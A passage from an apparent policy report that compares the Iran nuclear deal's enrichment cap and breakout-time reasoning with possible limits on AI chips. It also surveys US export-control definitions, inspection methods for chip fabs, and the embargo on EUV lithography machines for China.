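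That depended on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) noticing a violation quickly. They could visit Natanz daily and use instruments that measured enrichment continuously. If they suspected activity at an undeclared site, settling a dispute over access could take up to 24 days. That delay is tolerable when breakout takes a year, but much less so when it takes two months.

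### Measuring the work of enrichment

Engineers judge how close uranium is to weapons grade by separative work, the amount of separating the centrifuges have to do, because the enrichment percentage is a poor guide. They measure it in separative work units (SWU).

A plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass T of depleted leftovers, called tails. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 must balance in the same way. If x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a material, then:

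value function: V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Suppose that a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, at 0.711%, and leaves 0.3% in the tails:

1. The feed needed is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or 218.2 kg, which leaves 217.2 kg of tails.
2. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
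3. Multiplying each by its mass gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

The same calculation for other starting materials, again with 0.3% tails, gives the following:

| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed per kg at 90% | Work remaining | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 193 SWU | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 69 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 18 SWU | 90% |
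| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4.5 SWU | 98% |

Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes almost two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, even though the percentage is far lower. About one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. At 3.67%, it is about one in 27, because the centrifuges have removed most of the unwanted atoms.

The exact share depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the tails during the final stage. If the tails contain 0.711%, the level in natural uranium, only 52 SWU remain and 73% of the work is done. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post that models Iranian breakout, assumes tails of 1.5%, which leaves about 40 SWU. A state in a hurry could choose the higher tails level if it had uranium to spare, since it would need about 41 kg of 3.67% material per kilogram of product instead of 27.

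### Why the cap needed other limits beside it

Enriched uranium is stored work. Ignoring the time needed to rearrange the cascades, breakout time is roughly:

(work needed for one bomb − work already stored in the stockpile) / work the centrifuges can do per year

The enrichment cap limits the enrichment work already done on each kilogram of uranium, and the stockpile limit controls the number of kilograms. The centrifuge limits restrict how much enrichment work Iran can do each year. If any one of the three is missing, the time Iran needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb falls sharply.

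The Washington Institute estimates that one bomb needs about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium and that an IR-1 centrifuge produces 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. Making that much weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,200 SWU, at 193 SWU per kilogram. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, which already took about 950 SWU to enrich. The table uses these figures and, for cases without the centrifuge limit, an assumed total of about 19,000 machines, the number Iran had installed before the deal.

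| Limits in force | Work remaining for one bomb | Idealized breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | about 4,300 SWU | 10–14 months |
| No stockpile limit | about 1,900 SWU | 4–6 months |
| No centrifuge limit | about 4,300 SWU | 3–4 months |
| No enrichment cap, with the 300 kg of gas at 20% | about 500 SWU | 1–2 months |
| Enrichment cap only | about 1,900 SWU | 1–2 months |

The cap alone would therefore not have increased the warning time. Before the deal, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium could have supplied about seven warheads after further enrichment, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The deal required Iran to get rid of nearly all of that stock. The cap still mattered, because the same 300 kg at 20% would have been enough for a bomb within weeks.

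These estimates depend on how well the centrifuges work. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* described 1 SWU per machine as a reasonable average and consistent with the official estimate of one year. Breakout time was also sensitive to small breaches of the stockpile limit. A policy brief from the Belfer Center warned that Iran was producing about 100 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, and that if it kept the surplus, breakout time would halve within a few months, even with no new centrifuges.

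### Enrichment since the American withdrawal

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching to about 4.5%. It reached 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April. The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. That would be enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, which would take only about 120 SWU per bomb. *Coming Up Short* assumes that a modern centrifuge produces 6 SWU a year. At that rate, a single cascade of 170 could do the remaining work for one bomb in about six weeks.

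Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that began on 13 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except possibly one at Isfahan. Iran had declared that plant the day before the attacks began, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the day they started. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

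A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but the talks had stalled by late August, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on U.S., Iran to resume negotiations* (2026). The IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium stockpile dates from the day the 2025 bombing began. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

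Diplomats are still arguing over enrichment. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reports that António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, suggested that Iran could reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for American acceptance of civilian enrichment. On 6 December 2026 Iran's mission in Vienna objected that no binding international instrument sets a ceiling of 3%, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The exact level of the cap would matter less than the other limits in a deal. Under the other limits of 2015, lowering the cap from 3.67% to 3% would have added only about three weeks to breakout time.

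Restoring those limits would no longer bring back the year of warning. *Coming Up Short* first models the original deal. It assumes that Iran starts with 5,000 SWU of annual capacity and 300 kg of 3.67% uranium, and adds two cascades of old centrifuges a month. Iran then needs seven months to accumulate enough 3.67% uranium and almost two more to enrich it to 90%. Time spent reconfiguring the plant brings the total closer to a year.

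By 2025 Iran had shown that it could install about six cascades a month, using much better machines than in 2015. With that ability, the 2015 limits would leave a breakout time of only four to five months. Eliminating every centrifuge and all enriched uranium, the strictest possible cap, would raise it to perhaps six or seven months, because Iran could rebuild so quickly. This estimate assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them fast enough, which is uncertain after two wars. A similar problem could arise with chips, because engineers who develop an advanced process before a ceiling takes effect will still know how to run it afterwards.

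### How far the comparison with chips holds

Uranium at 3.67% cannot make a bomb in any amount without further enrichment, because it contains so much uranium-238 that the fast chain reaction needed for an explosion would die out. Limiting a state to weaker chips creates no such barrier to training AI models. Companies already divide the arithmetic among thousands of accelerators, so a state with older chips could do the same computation by connecting more of them, though the chips would spend more time exchanging data.

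For this reason, the deal's rule on centrifuge types is a better model for a node ceiling. An IR-1 does up to 1 SWU a year, while *Coming Up Short* puts the newer IR-6 at about 6. Restricting Iran to IR-1s kept the output of each machine low, but six of them could still do the work of one IR-6, so the negotiators also had to limit how many Iran could run. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that a four-week breakout from a 300 kg stockpile would require 13 times the permitted capacity. That is about 66,000 IR-1s, or 11,000 machines as good as the IR-6. A node ceiling with no limit on wafers or accelerators would be like restricting Iran to IR-1s but letting it install 66,000 of them.

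Enrichment is also easier to define and check. It is a ratio of atoms, measured on a continuous scale, so 3.67% means the same thing in every laboratory. Node names have no fixed meaning, and pitch is only a rough guide to computing power. Inspectors can use the value function to calculate how much enrichment work remains between 3.67% and 90%, but no similar formula converts a pitch into a distance from dangerous AI. Chip design, memory and software also matter, and their effects would have to be estimated from the performance of real accelerators.

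The two technologies also differ in what a state can do with its legal stock when it breaks out. Iran could feed its 3.67% uranium back into the centrifuges with almost two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for weapons grade already done. A finished 28 nm chip cannot be turned into a 3 nm chip, so a stock of legal chips does not shorten the path to a more advanced node. The fab has to obtain better equipment and learn to run a finer process. Legal chips do shorten the path to a large training run, because the state can use them as they are. Training does not use them up, so the same accelerators can serve for one run after another.

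The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant from year to year, whereas better algorithms would steadily shorten the warning that a node ceiling gives. The Iran deal was also due to weaken over time, since its centrifuge limits were set to end after ten years, five years before the enrichment cap. But the negotiators knew that date in advance, and no one can know when an algorithmic discovery will come.

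Chipmaking may be easier to control than uranium enrichment in one respect. Iran hid centrifuges underground, and the IAEA has lost track of an entire enrichment plant. An advanced fab is too large and complex to hide so easily, as Koopmanschap and Barten argued.

### Building an AI pause around breakout time

In September 2026 an advocate of an AI pause proposed borrowing the Iran deal's target instead of its cap. The proposal, written ahead of an expected summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would limit AI systems so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, meaning systems that can improve themselves without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The advocate chose that margin because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment, and a team expected to need three years might need only one.

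This approach allows trade-offs between limits. Under the proposal, a pause permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as one permitting an older model and twice as many chips. If someone leaked a better algorithm, the overseers could lower the permitted level of AI, even by ordering companies to delete the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their best models.

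Model weights resemble enriched uranium more closely than chips do, because they store work already done and a developer can train them further. Accelerators correspond to centrifuges, and fabs to the factories that make centrifuges. In this comparison, a node ceiling acts two steps away from the danger. The Iran deal also included controls on centrifuge manufacturing, and it kept centrifuge rotors under surveillance for five years longer than it capped enrichment.

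Deleting weights would gain only limited time, because governments could not recall those already public. The advocate believed that fully self-improving AI was one to two years away, and that the best models with publicly downloadable weights were six to eight months behind the leaders. At the existing pace, deleting every model better than those would leave a breakout time of about one and a half to two and a half years. To be sure of two to three years, governments would also have to slow progress by restricting chips and research. A node ceiling could help, but only gradually.

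The advocate fairly blames the deal's collapse in 2018 mainly on politics, since the United States left while Iran was still keeping to the main limits. But the design relied on Iran remaining slow at building centrifuges, and Iran sped up once the deal broke down. A pause between the United States and China would face a further difficulty, because it would have to limit both countries, while the Iran deal placed nuclear limits only on Iran. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* considers nuclear arms control, with its declared thresholds and verification, the right template for governing AI, but questions whether Beijing would pause while American companies held a lead, or whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not verify.

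## How export law has drawn a line between process nodes

Chipmaking has no measure as clear as the Iran deal's enrichment percentage. For more than two decades, American officials have tried substitutes in export law, including generations, node names, transistor shapes, transistor counts and the accuracy of scanners, the lithography machines that sweep a pattern across the wafer. A treaty could borrow any of these measures, but it would use them differently because treaty inspectors could enter the fab, while an exporting country mostly can't monitor a machine after shipping it.

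### Two generations behind

Around 2000, American officials tried to keep China's fabs at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the most advanced commercial production. No regulation mentioned this practice, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at what was then the General Accounting Office. Senior export control officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments described it to the auditors in March 2001. In later comments, both departments and the State Department denied that it was policy, though Commerce also wrote that it limited certain exports to two generations behind.

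The practice did not meet its own standard. The table compares the smallest features that fabs in the two countries could make. The last row comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a follow-up report.

| Year | China (nm) | United States (nm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 1994–95 | 3,000 | 350 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 800 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 350 | 180 | 1.9 |
| 2001–02 | 180 | 130 | 1.4 |
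| 2008 | 65 | 45 | 1.4 |

By 2002 China's best fabs were only one generation behind. Each generation shrinks features by a factor of about 1.4. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls, but it was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. No member could veto another's sales, and other countries sold China the equipment it wanted. In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order for an American mask-making machine because the licence was taking too long, and bought a Swedish one. The Commerce Department later let SMIC buy a more advanced American model.

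The licences came close to being node ceilings. GAO found that they typically limited the feature size of the chips a buyer could make with the machine. However, American officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in five years. The Chinese government decided when checks could take place, and 700 checks on exports of all kinds were outstanding.

By 2008 Washington had begun to rely more on trusted buyers. A programme introduced in June 2007 let selected Chinese companies receive some equipment without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. GAO recommended suspending the programme because Commerce had no specific agreement with Beijing on these reviews and had not finished the procedures for carrying them out. A treaty would need both in place before any fab could operate under a ceiling.

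A limit of "two generations behind" the leading companies also rises whenever they advance. It may preserve a lead, but it does not stop anyone's chips from improving. A treaty meant to slow AI would need a fixed limit.

### The 2022 definition of advanced logic

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) restricted exports of American tools to any Chinese fab able to make chips beyond certain thresholds. For logic chips, which do the computing, the threshold combined a node name with the shape of the transistor. In a planar transistor, the gate that switches the current lies flat on the silicon. In newer, non-planar designs, the gate wraps around an upright fin (a FinFET) or surrounds the channel completely (gate-all-around).

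The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, defines the threshold so that a chip meets it by being at 16 or 14 nm or below, or by being non-planar. In a public briefing, the bureau described the threshold as non-planar chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, as if a chip had to meet both conditions. If it did, a fab could escape the rule by calling its FinFET process "17 nm". Under the actual wording, fins are enough to bring a chip within the definition, and anyone with a suitable microscope can see them.

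The node half of the test is weaker because it refers to a chart of node ranges in a 2016 industry roadmap, and so still relies on the industry's own labels.

A fab can also comply with this definition while learning much of what it needs for a finer process. TSMC's 20 nm process used planar transistors, but its wires were as fine as those in its 16 nm process. A fab that copied it could practise double patterning without crossing the legal line. Its transistors would waste more power, but its engineers would have less to learn if the ceiling collapsed.

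### Limits on memory

AI accelerators also need memory. The 2022 rules set the threshold at a half-pitch of 18 nm for DRAM, which also goes into HBM, and at 128 layers for NAND, the flash memory used for storage. Layers are easy to count, but a maker could stop at 127 and store more bits in each cell.

The DRAM limit was much harder to define. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), the limit at first covered the process used by the Chinese memory maker CXMT, but the 2023 rules changed how half-pitch is calculated, which put the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process 19 nm.

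In December 2024 the bureau replaced the half-pitch with physical measurements, then revised them six weeks later.

| Date | A DRAM chip counted as advanced if it had |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | a half-pitch of 18 nm or less |
| December 2024 | a cell smaller than 0.0019 µm², or more than 0.288 gigabits per mm² |
| January 2025 | a cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², or more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias |

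The December figures came from the industry roadmap. They match a standard layout in which each memory cell occupies six squares with sides one half-pitch long. At a half-pitch of 18 nm, the cell area is 6 × 18 × 18 = 1,944 nm², or 0.00194 µm². But chips that manufacturers classed as 18 nm had larger cells. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the roadmap's definition described a theoretical model and missed memory that the Bureau had meant to cover. Under the same formula, the new limit of 0.0026 µm² corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm.

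Treaty drafters could easily make the same mistake if they set a limit without measuring actual chips.

The third condition covers through-silicon vias, the vertical wires through a die that HBM makers use to connect stacked dies. Without it, a company could stack DRAM with larger cells and still get memory fast enough for AI. The density test also accounts for stacking, because it divides the capacity of the whole stack by the area of its base. A maker could still try to design a stack with fewer than 3,000 vias per die, but the memory would be slower.

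### Counting transistors

The foundry rule addresses cases in which a contract chipmaker does not know what its customer has designed. Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese design companies, according to Patel and colleagues. Under earlier guidance, chipmakers were supposed to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau found that a chip could exceed the performance limits with fewer transistors.

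Under the new rule, a contract chipmaker must presume that any logic chip it exports is a controlled data-centre chip if it has non-planar transistors or comes from a 16/14 nm or finer process. It can overcome the presumption in two main ways:

1. A designer that the US government has approved, or that meets certain other conditions, attests that the chip's performance is below the limits.
2. The chipmaker, or an approved packaging company, confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Packages without HBM may have up to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, which may be a drafting slip.

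The chipmaker may estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit per square millimetre. At 50 million per square millimetre, the estimate for a 600 mm² die is 30 billion. The method usually overestimates, because few designs fill all the available space, so a result below the limit is safe.

The Bureau of Industry and Security preferred process node and transistor count because other companies in the supply chain could verify them. A chipmaker always knows which process it is running, but its contracts may forbid it from analysing a customer's design.

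The transistor count covers all the advanced logic dies in a package, so a designer cannot evade the limit by splitting a large processor into several dies and packaging them together. The designer could still evade the limit by packaging the dies separately, each package with fewer than 30 billion transistors, and connecting them on a circuit board. A rack of these packages could do the work of a controlled accelerator, though less efficiently.

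### Performance density

American law also limits how much arithmetic a chip does for its size. The calculation starts with total processing performance (TPP), the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. Then:

performance density = TPP / area of the non-planar logic dies in mm²

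The strictest category in the January 2025 text covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A second category covers less powerful chips, including those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

A designer can pass the density test by making the chip bigger. Consider three chips with a TPP of 2,000:

- At 300 mm², the density is 6.7, and the chip falls in the strictest category.
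- At 400 mm², it is 5.0, and the chip falls in the second.
- At 700 mm², it is 2.9, and the chip escapes both.

The third chip is as fast as the first but uses more than twice as much silicon. Export controls are meant to limit what the buyer can compute, so this counts as evasion. Eight such chips would give a buyer a combined TPP of 16,000.

Under a treaty, wasting silicon in this way would be the goal. A 300 mm wafer is about 70,700 mm² in area. If no chip could exceed a performance density of 5.92, a full wafer could yield at most about 26,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, even with no defects or waste at the edges. A cap on performance density therefore limits compute per wafer more directly than a limit on pitch does.

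But the density limit restricts chip designs, not the fab's process. A 3 nm fab could make chips that met the limit for years, then switch to a better design as soon as its government left the treaty. The formula would also need changing for a low ceiling, because it counts only the area of non-planar dies. A 28 nm chip is planar, so its counted area is zero and its density is undefined.

### Limits on scanners

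The rules on scanners classify them by their specifications. The American list covers any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV without naming it. A 193 nm scanner falls in the same category if it has a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay (alignment error) of 1.50 nm or less.

Officials calculate the resolution from the Rayleigh criterion, with k₁ set at 0.25. At a wavelength of 193 nm, a resolution of 45 nm requires a numerical aperture of 0.25 × 193 / 45, or about 1.07. Only immersion scanners reach that, so in practice the test separates them from dry machines but gives no further indication of how fine a pattern a fab can make.

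The choice of k₁ can decide whether a scanner is controlled. The Wassenaar list also uses 45 nm but sets k₁ at 0.35. That value raises the calculated resolution of ASML's immersion scanners from about 36 nm to 50 nm, so they are not covered.

American rules also sort immersion scanners by overlay. Those with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm fall into a separate category, with narrower restrictions aimed mainly at listed companies and advanced fabs. The Netherlands also adopted the 1.50 nm limit in 2023, but it did not extend its controls to more immersion scanners until September 2024, as Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, recount in *The Lithography Loophole*. Chinese companies used the roughly two years after the first American rules to stockpile equipment.

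An overlay limit works best against double exposure and less well against self-aligned patterning, which depends on alignment mainly for the cuts and the connections between layers. A less accurate scanner would reduce the fab's yield but might not stop production.

A fab could also buy a permitted scanner and upgrade it. The foundry rule added controls on upgrades, but one paragraph covers only items that improve both resolution and overlay. With k₁ and the wavelength fixed, the calculated resolution can improve only if the numerical aperture rises, which would require a new lens. Read literally, the paragraph would not cover an upgrade that improved only overlay, although separate rules cover components specially designed for these scanners.

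Other parts of the list are more useful models for a treaty. They cover software for designing multipatterned chips and any upgrade that raises a controlled scanner's output by more than 1%. They also cover two kinds of machine that a ban on EUV alone would not cover: imprint machines, which stamp patterns into the resist, and electron-beam machines, which draw them directly.

### Two buildings joined by a bridge

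Many of the American restrictions depend on who is buying a tool and what the buyer intends to make. Such rules can have little effect in practice, as two SMIC fabs show. The fabs are connected by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. Patel and colleagues describe them as effectively one fab, but American regulators treated them as two. One made advanced logic and was on the US government's Entity List of restricted companies and sites. The other was supposed to run only older processes, so it could import nearly all the same equipment.

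SMIC could leave the tools in place and send wafers across the bridge for the steps that needed the imported machines, then bring them back. Patel and colleagues do not document individual wafers making this trip, but they argue that outsiders had no good reason to assume that none did.

They also warned that a company could have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) clarified that moving a tool from a warehouse to the fab for which the exporter intended it needs no new licence, but diverting it to a different user or use does. The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the parties intended and where the tool ended up.

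The same December 2024 rule extended American control to more foreign-made equipment, covering certain tools made with American technology and tools containing chips that other companies made with American equipment. Officials told exporters to suspect that a tool contained such chips if it had any chips at all and was bound for certain listed Chinese companies. The rule helps with foreign suppliers but does not show what happens inside a Chinese fab. Patel and colleagues concluded that, because governments cannot control how a buyer uses a tool after it arrives, they should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

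### Rules based on what a tool can do

Fedasiuk and Torres would regulate lithography tools by their technical capability instead of the buyer's declared process. A tool's wavelength, aperture and overlay are measurable, so officials would not have to prove what an importer intended. The United States would also refuse by default exports of advanced lithography tools to anywhere in China, which would prevent an unlisted company from buying them for a listed one. It would press its allies to stop servicing immersion scanners already in China, which need specialized maintenance about every six months.

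The scale of China's purchases strengthens their argument. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies acquired about 90 immersion scanners in 2024 alone. At 275 wafers an hour, one scanner running without a break could make 2.4 million exposures a year. They calculate that all 90 scanners could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. Real output would be much lower, because no scanner runs all year and a fab needs many other machines, but lithography capacity alone would not keep production small.

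Such controls would be expensive for suppliers. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Fedasiuk and Torres expect friction with the Netherlands and retaliation from China, and accept that smugglers might bring components into China and assemble the machines there. They think preserving an American lead in AI justifies these drawbacks. A treaty would have a different goal, so it would not necessarily bring that benefit.

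Capability rules also affect ordinary chipmaking, because 28 nm fabs need immersion scanners, which can also make more advanced chips. A treaty that banned every tool capable of advanced work would close much of the mature industry that a 28 nm ceiling was meant to permit, but if the tools were allowed, inspectors would have to check how fabs used them.

Congress has been considering a broad capability rule in the MATCH Act. The bill would ban the sale and servicing of critical chipmaking tools, including immersion scanners, for China. It would first give allies a fixed period to adopt similar controls, then require the United States to act alone.

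Its supporters have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by October 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export-control bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval needed.

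*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 8 December 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose the act.

### Checking a ceiling inside a declared fab

Treaty inspectors could follow the equipment into the fab, which American export officials could not do. They could list the tools, read the scanners' logs and examine some of the wafers, and these checks would complement one another.

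Inspectors would record the serial number and specifications of every important machine and compare the list with the manufacturers' shipping records. This should reliably reveal an EUV machine in a declared building. It would be less useful for checking a 28 nm ceiling, because fabs could still keep immersion scanners. An unusual amount of deposition and etching equipment would be a better sign that a fab was violating that ceiling.

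An inventory would miss software upgrades, and second-hand machines might be hard to trace. It would also miss anything outside the boundary the state declared, so the treaty should define a fab by where wafers can travel. Two buildings joined by a bridge would then count as one fab.

Scanner logs could show how a fab was using its machines. Suppose it declares 10,000 wafers a month and its permitted process needs 20 immersion exposures per wafer. The logs should then show about 200,000 exposures a month. If they showed 260,000, the extra 60,000 would be enough for 1,500 wafers of a finer process that needed 40 exposures per wafer.

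But the total would never match exactly, because fabs run test wafers and repeat failed exposures. If the total normally varied by 5%, a fab could hide 10,000 exposures a month, enough for 250 forbidden wafers. With 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 50%, that would make 7,500 accelerators. Self-aligned patterning would be even harder to detect because it replaces some exposures with deposition and etching. Inspectors would need the logs from those machines too. The fab could also falsify its logs unless inspectors controlled the recording equipment.

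The wafers would be the strongest evidence. Inspectors could choose them at random, cut a thin slice from one die on each, and use an electron microscope to measure the gate and metal pitches and look for fins. Making a chip takes about two months, according to GAO, so monthly visits should find most wafers before they leave the building. Fabs build transistors before wiring, so a half-finished wafer would show any fins but would not yet have wires to measure. Customers might object to anyone cutting up their designs, which is a reason to let inspectors record only a few dimensions.

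The number of wafers inspectors would need to sample depends on how much cheating they want to catch. If a fraction f of the wafers breaks the rules, the chance that n random samples miss all of them is (1 − f)ⁿ. For the 250 forbidden wafers above, f is about one in 40, and inspectors would need 119 samples to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes the fab could not remove the forbidden wafers before the inspectors arrived.

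Small development runs would be much harder to find. Fabs usually move wafers in batches of 25. If one batch among 10,000 wafers used a finer process, the same 119 samples would miss it about three times in four, and its 1,000 exposures would be too few to distinguish from normal variation in the logs. A batch that small would produce few useful accelerators, but it would let engineers keep practising a process they might later need for a breakout.

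## The embargo on EUV machines for China

The closest thing to a trial of an EUV ban began in 2019, when the Netherlands, under American pressure, refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Because this is a supplier's embargo, it offers little evidence of how states would behave under a treaty, but it does provide seven years of evidence on what a large country can do without the machines and how quickly it can learn to build them.

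### Inside the machine

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, as VerWey describes. The tin becomes a plasma at about 200,000°C and emits the light. Mirrors carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer, but each one absorbs some of it. If every mirror reflected 70%, a series of ten would pass on less than 3%, so the source has to be very powerful.

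Two platforms, called stages, carry the mask and the wafer. They must move in step during each exposure, or the pattern will blur or land in the wrong place. They must also be fast. ASML's *Strategic report* gives the throughput of its current standard model as 230 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, up from 160 an hour for the previous model.

ASML itself reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine. VerWey counts 5,000 suppliers and 100,000 parts. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors, which take months to produce. The laser comes from Germany's TRUMPF and from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought. A fab also needs blank masks and photoresist suited to EUV, which come mostly from Japan. A country that wanted to make chips with its own EUV machines would have to replace most of these suppliers or buy from them secretly.

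### Why only ASML makes it

EUV lithography originated outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented early results in 1986, and American national laboratories soon took up the idea. In 1997 Intel and its partners committed $250 million to the laboratories' work through a consortium called EUV LLC. The US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese lithography companies, which were then the market leaders. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory and buy 55% of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers.

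Rising costs drove out the remaining competitors. Suppliers quoted $15–20 million per machine in 2001, but the first preproduction machine cost $120 million in 2010. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML was also short of cash, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion in exchange for shares and further EUV development. The first products containing chips made with EUV appeared in 2019.

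ASML's monopoly therefore results from politics and cost as well as physics, and another country could break it if it spent enough. Forecasts about EUV have also been wrong before, as when several researchers declared in 2005 that it was "headed for failure".

ASML still makes few EUV machines. Its *Financial performance* lists 48 sold in 2025, including four High-NA models, and 44 in 2024. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use the machines, and ASML can sell them to American allies including Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

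### What the embargo has held back

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) says American pressure on the Netherlands began in 2018. ASML told Reuters it had never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the embargo "remarkably successful" because it forced China into years of expensive reverse-engineering.

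Three people connected with China's own programme told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed the country's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Their testimony is more persuasive than CNAS's praise, since CNAS wants tighter controls. Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, supports their account. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the chip performed like the one in a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

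The EUV embargo did not cause all of this delay. From 2022, the United States also restricted other tools, and no one has separated the effects. Chinese fabs could also use immersion DUV with multipatterning, as SMIC did to make 7 nm chips. According to CNAS, Chinese buyers took 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024. China still accounted for 33% of all the machines ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

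### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing mainly two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. The engineers failed to make it as small as ASML's, so they built it many times larger to get more power. At the time of the report, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

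Former ASML engineers built China's prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering the company's machines. Some worked under false names and carried identity cards in those names. The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while cameras film their desks. The mirrors are the main weakness, because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss.

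A second effort became public in October 2026, when the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims to use 90% Chinese components and that the source is three to five years from mass production. The main obstacles are long-term stability and power, since 15 watts is far too weak for commercial use. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, had earlier told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once it had a source that was powerful, reliable and clean enough.

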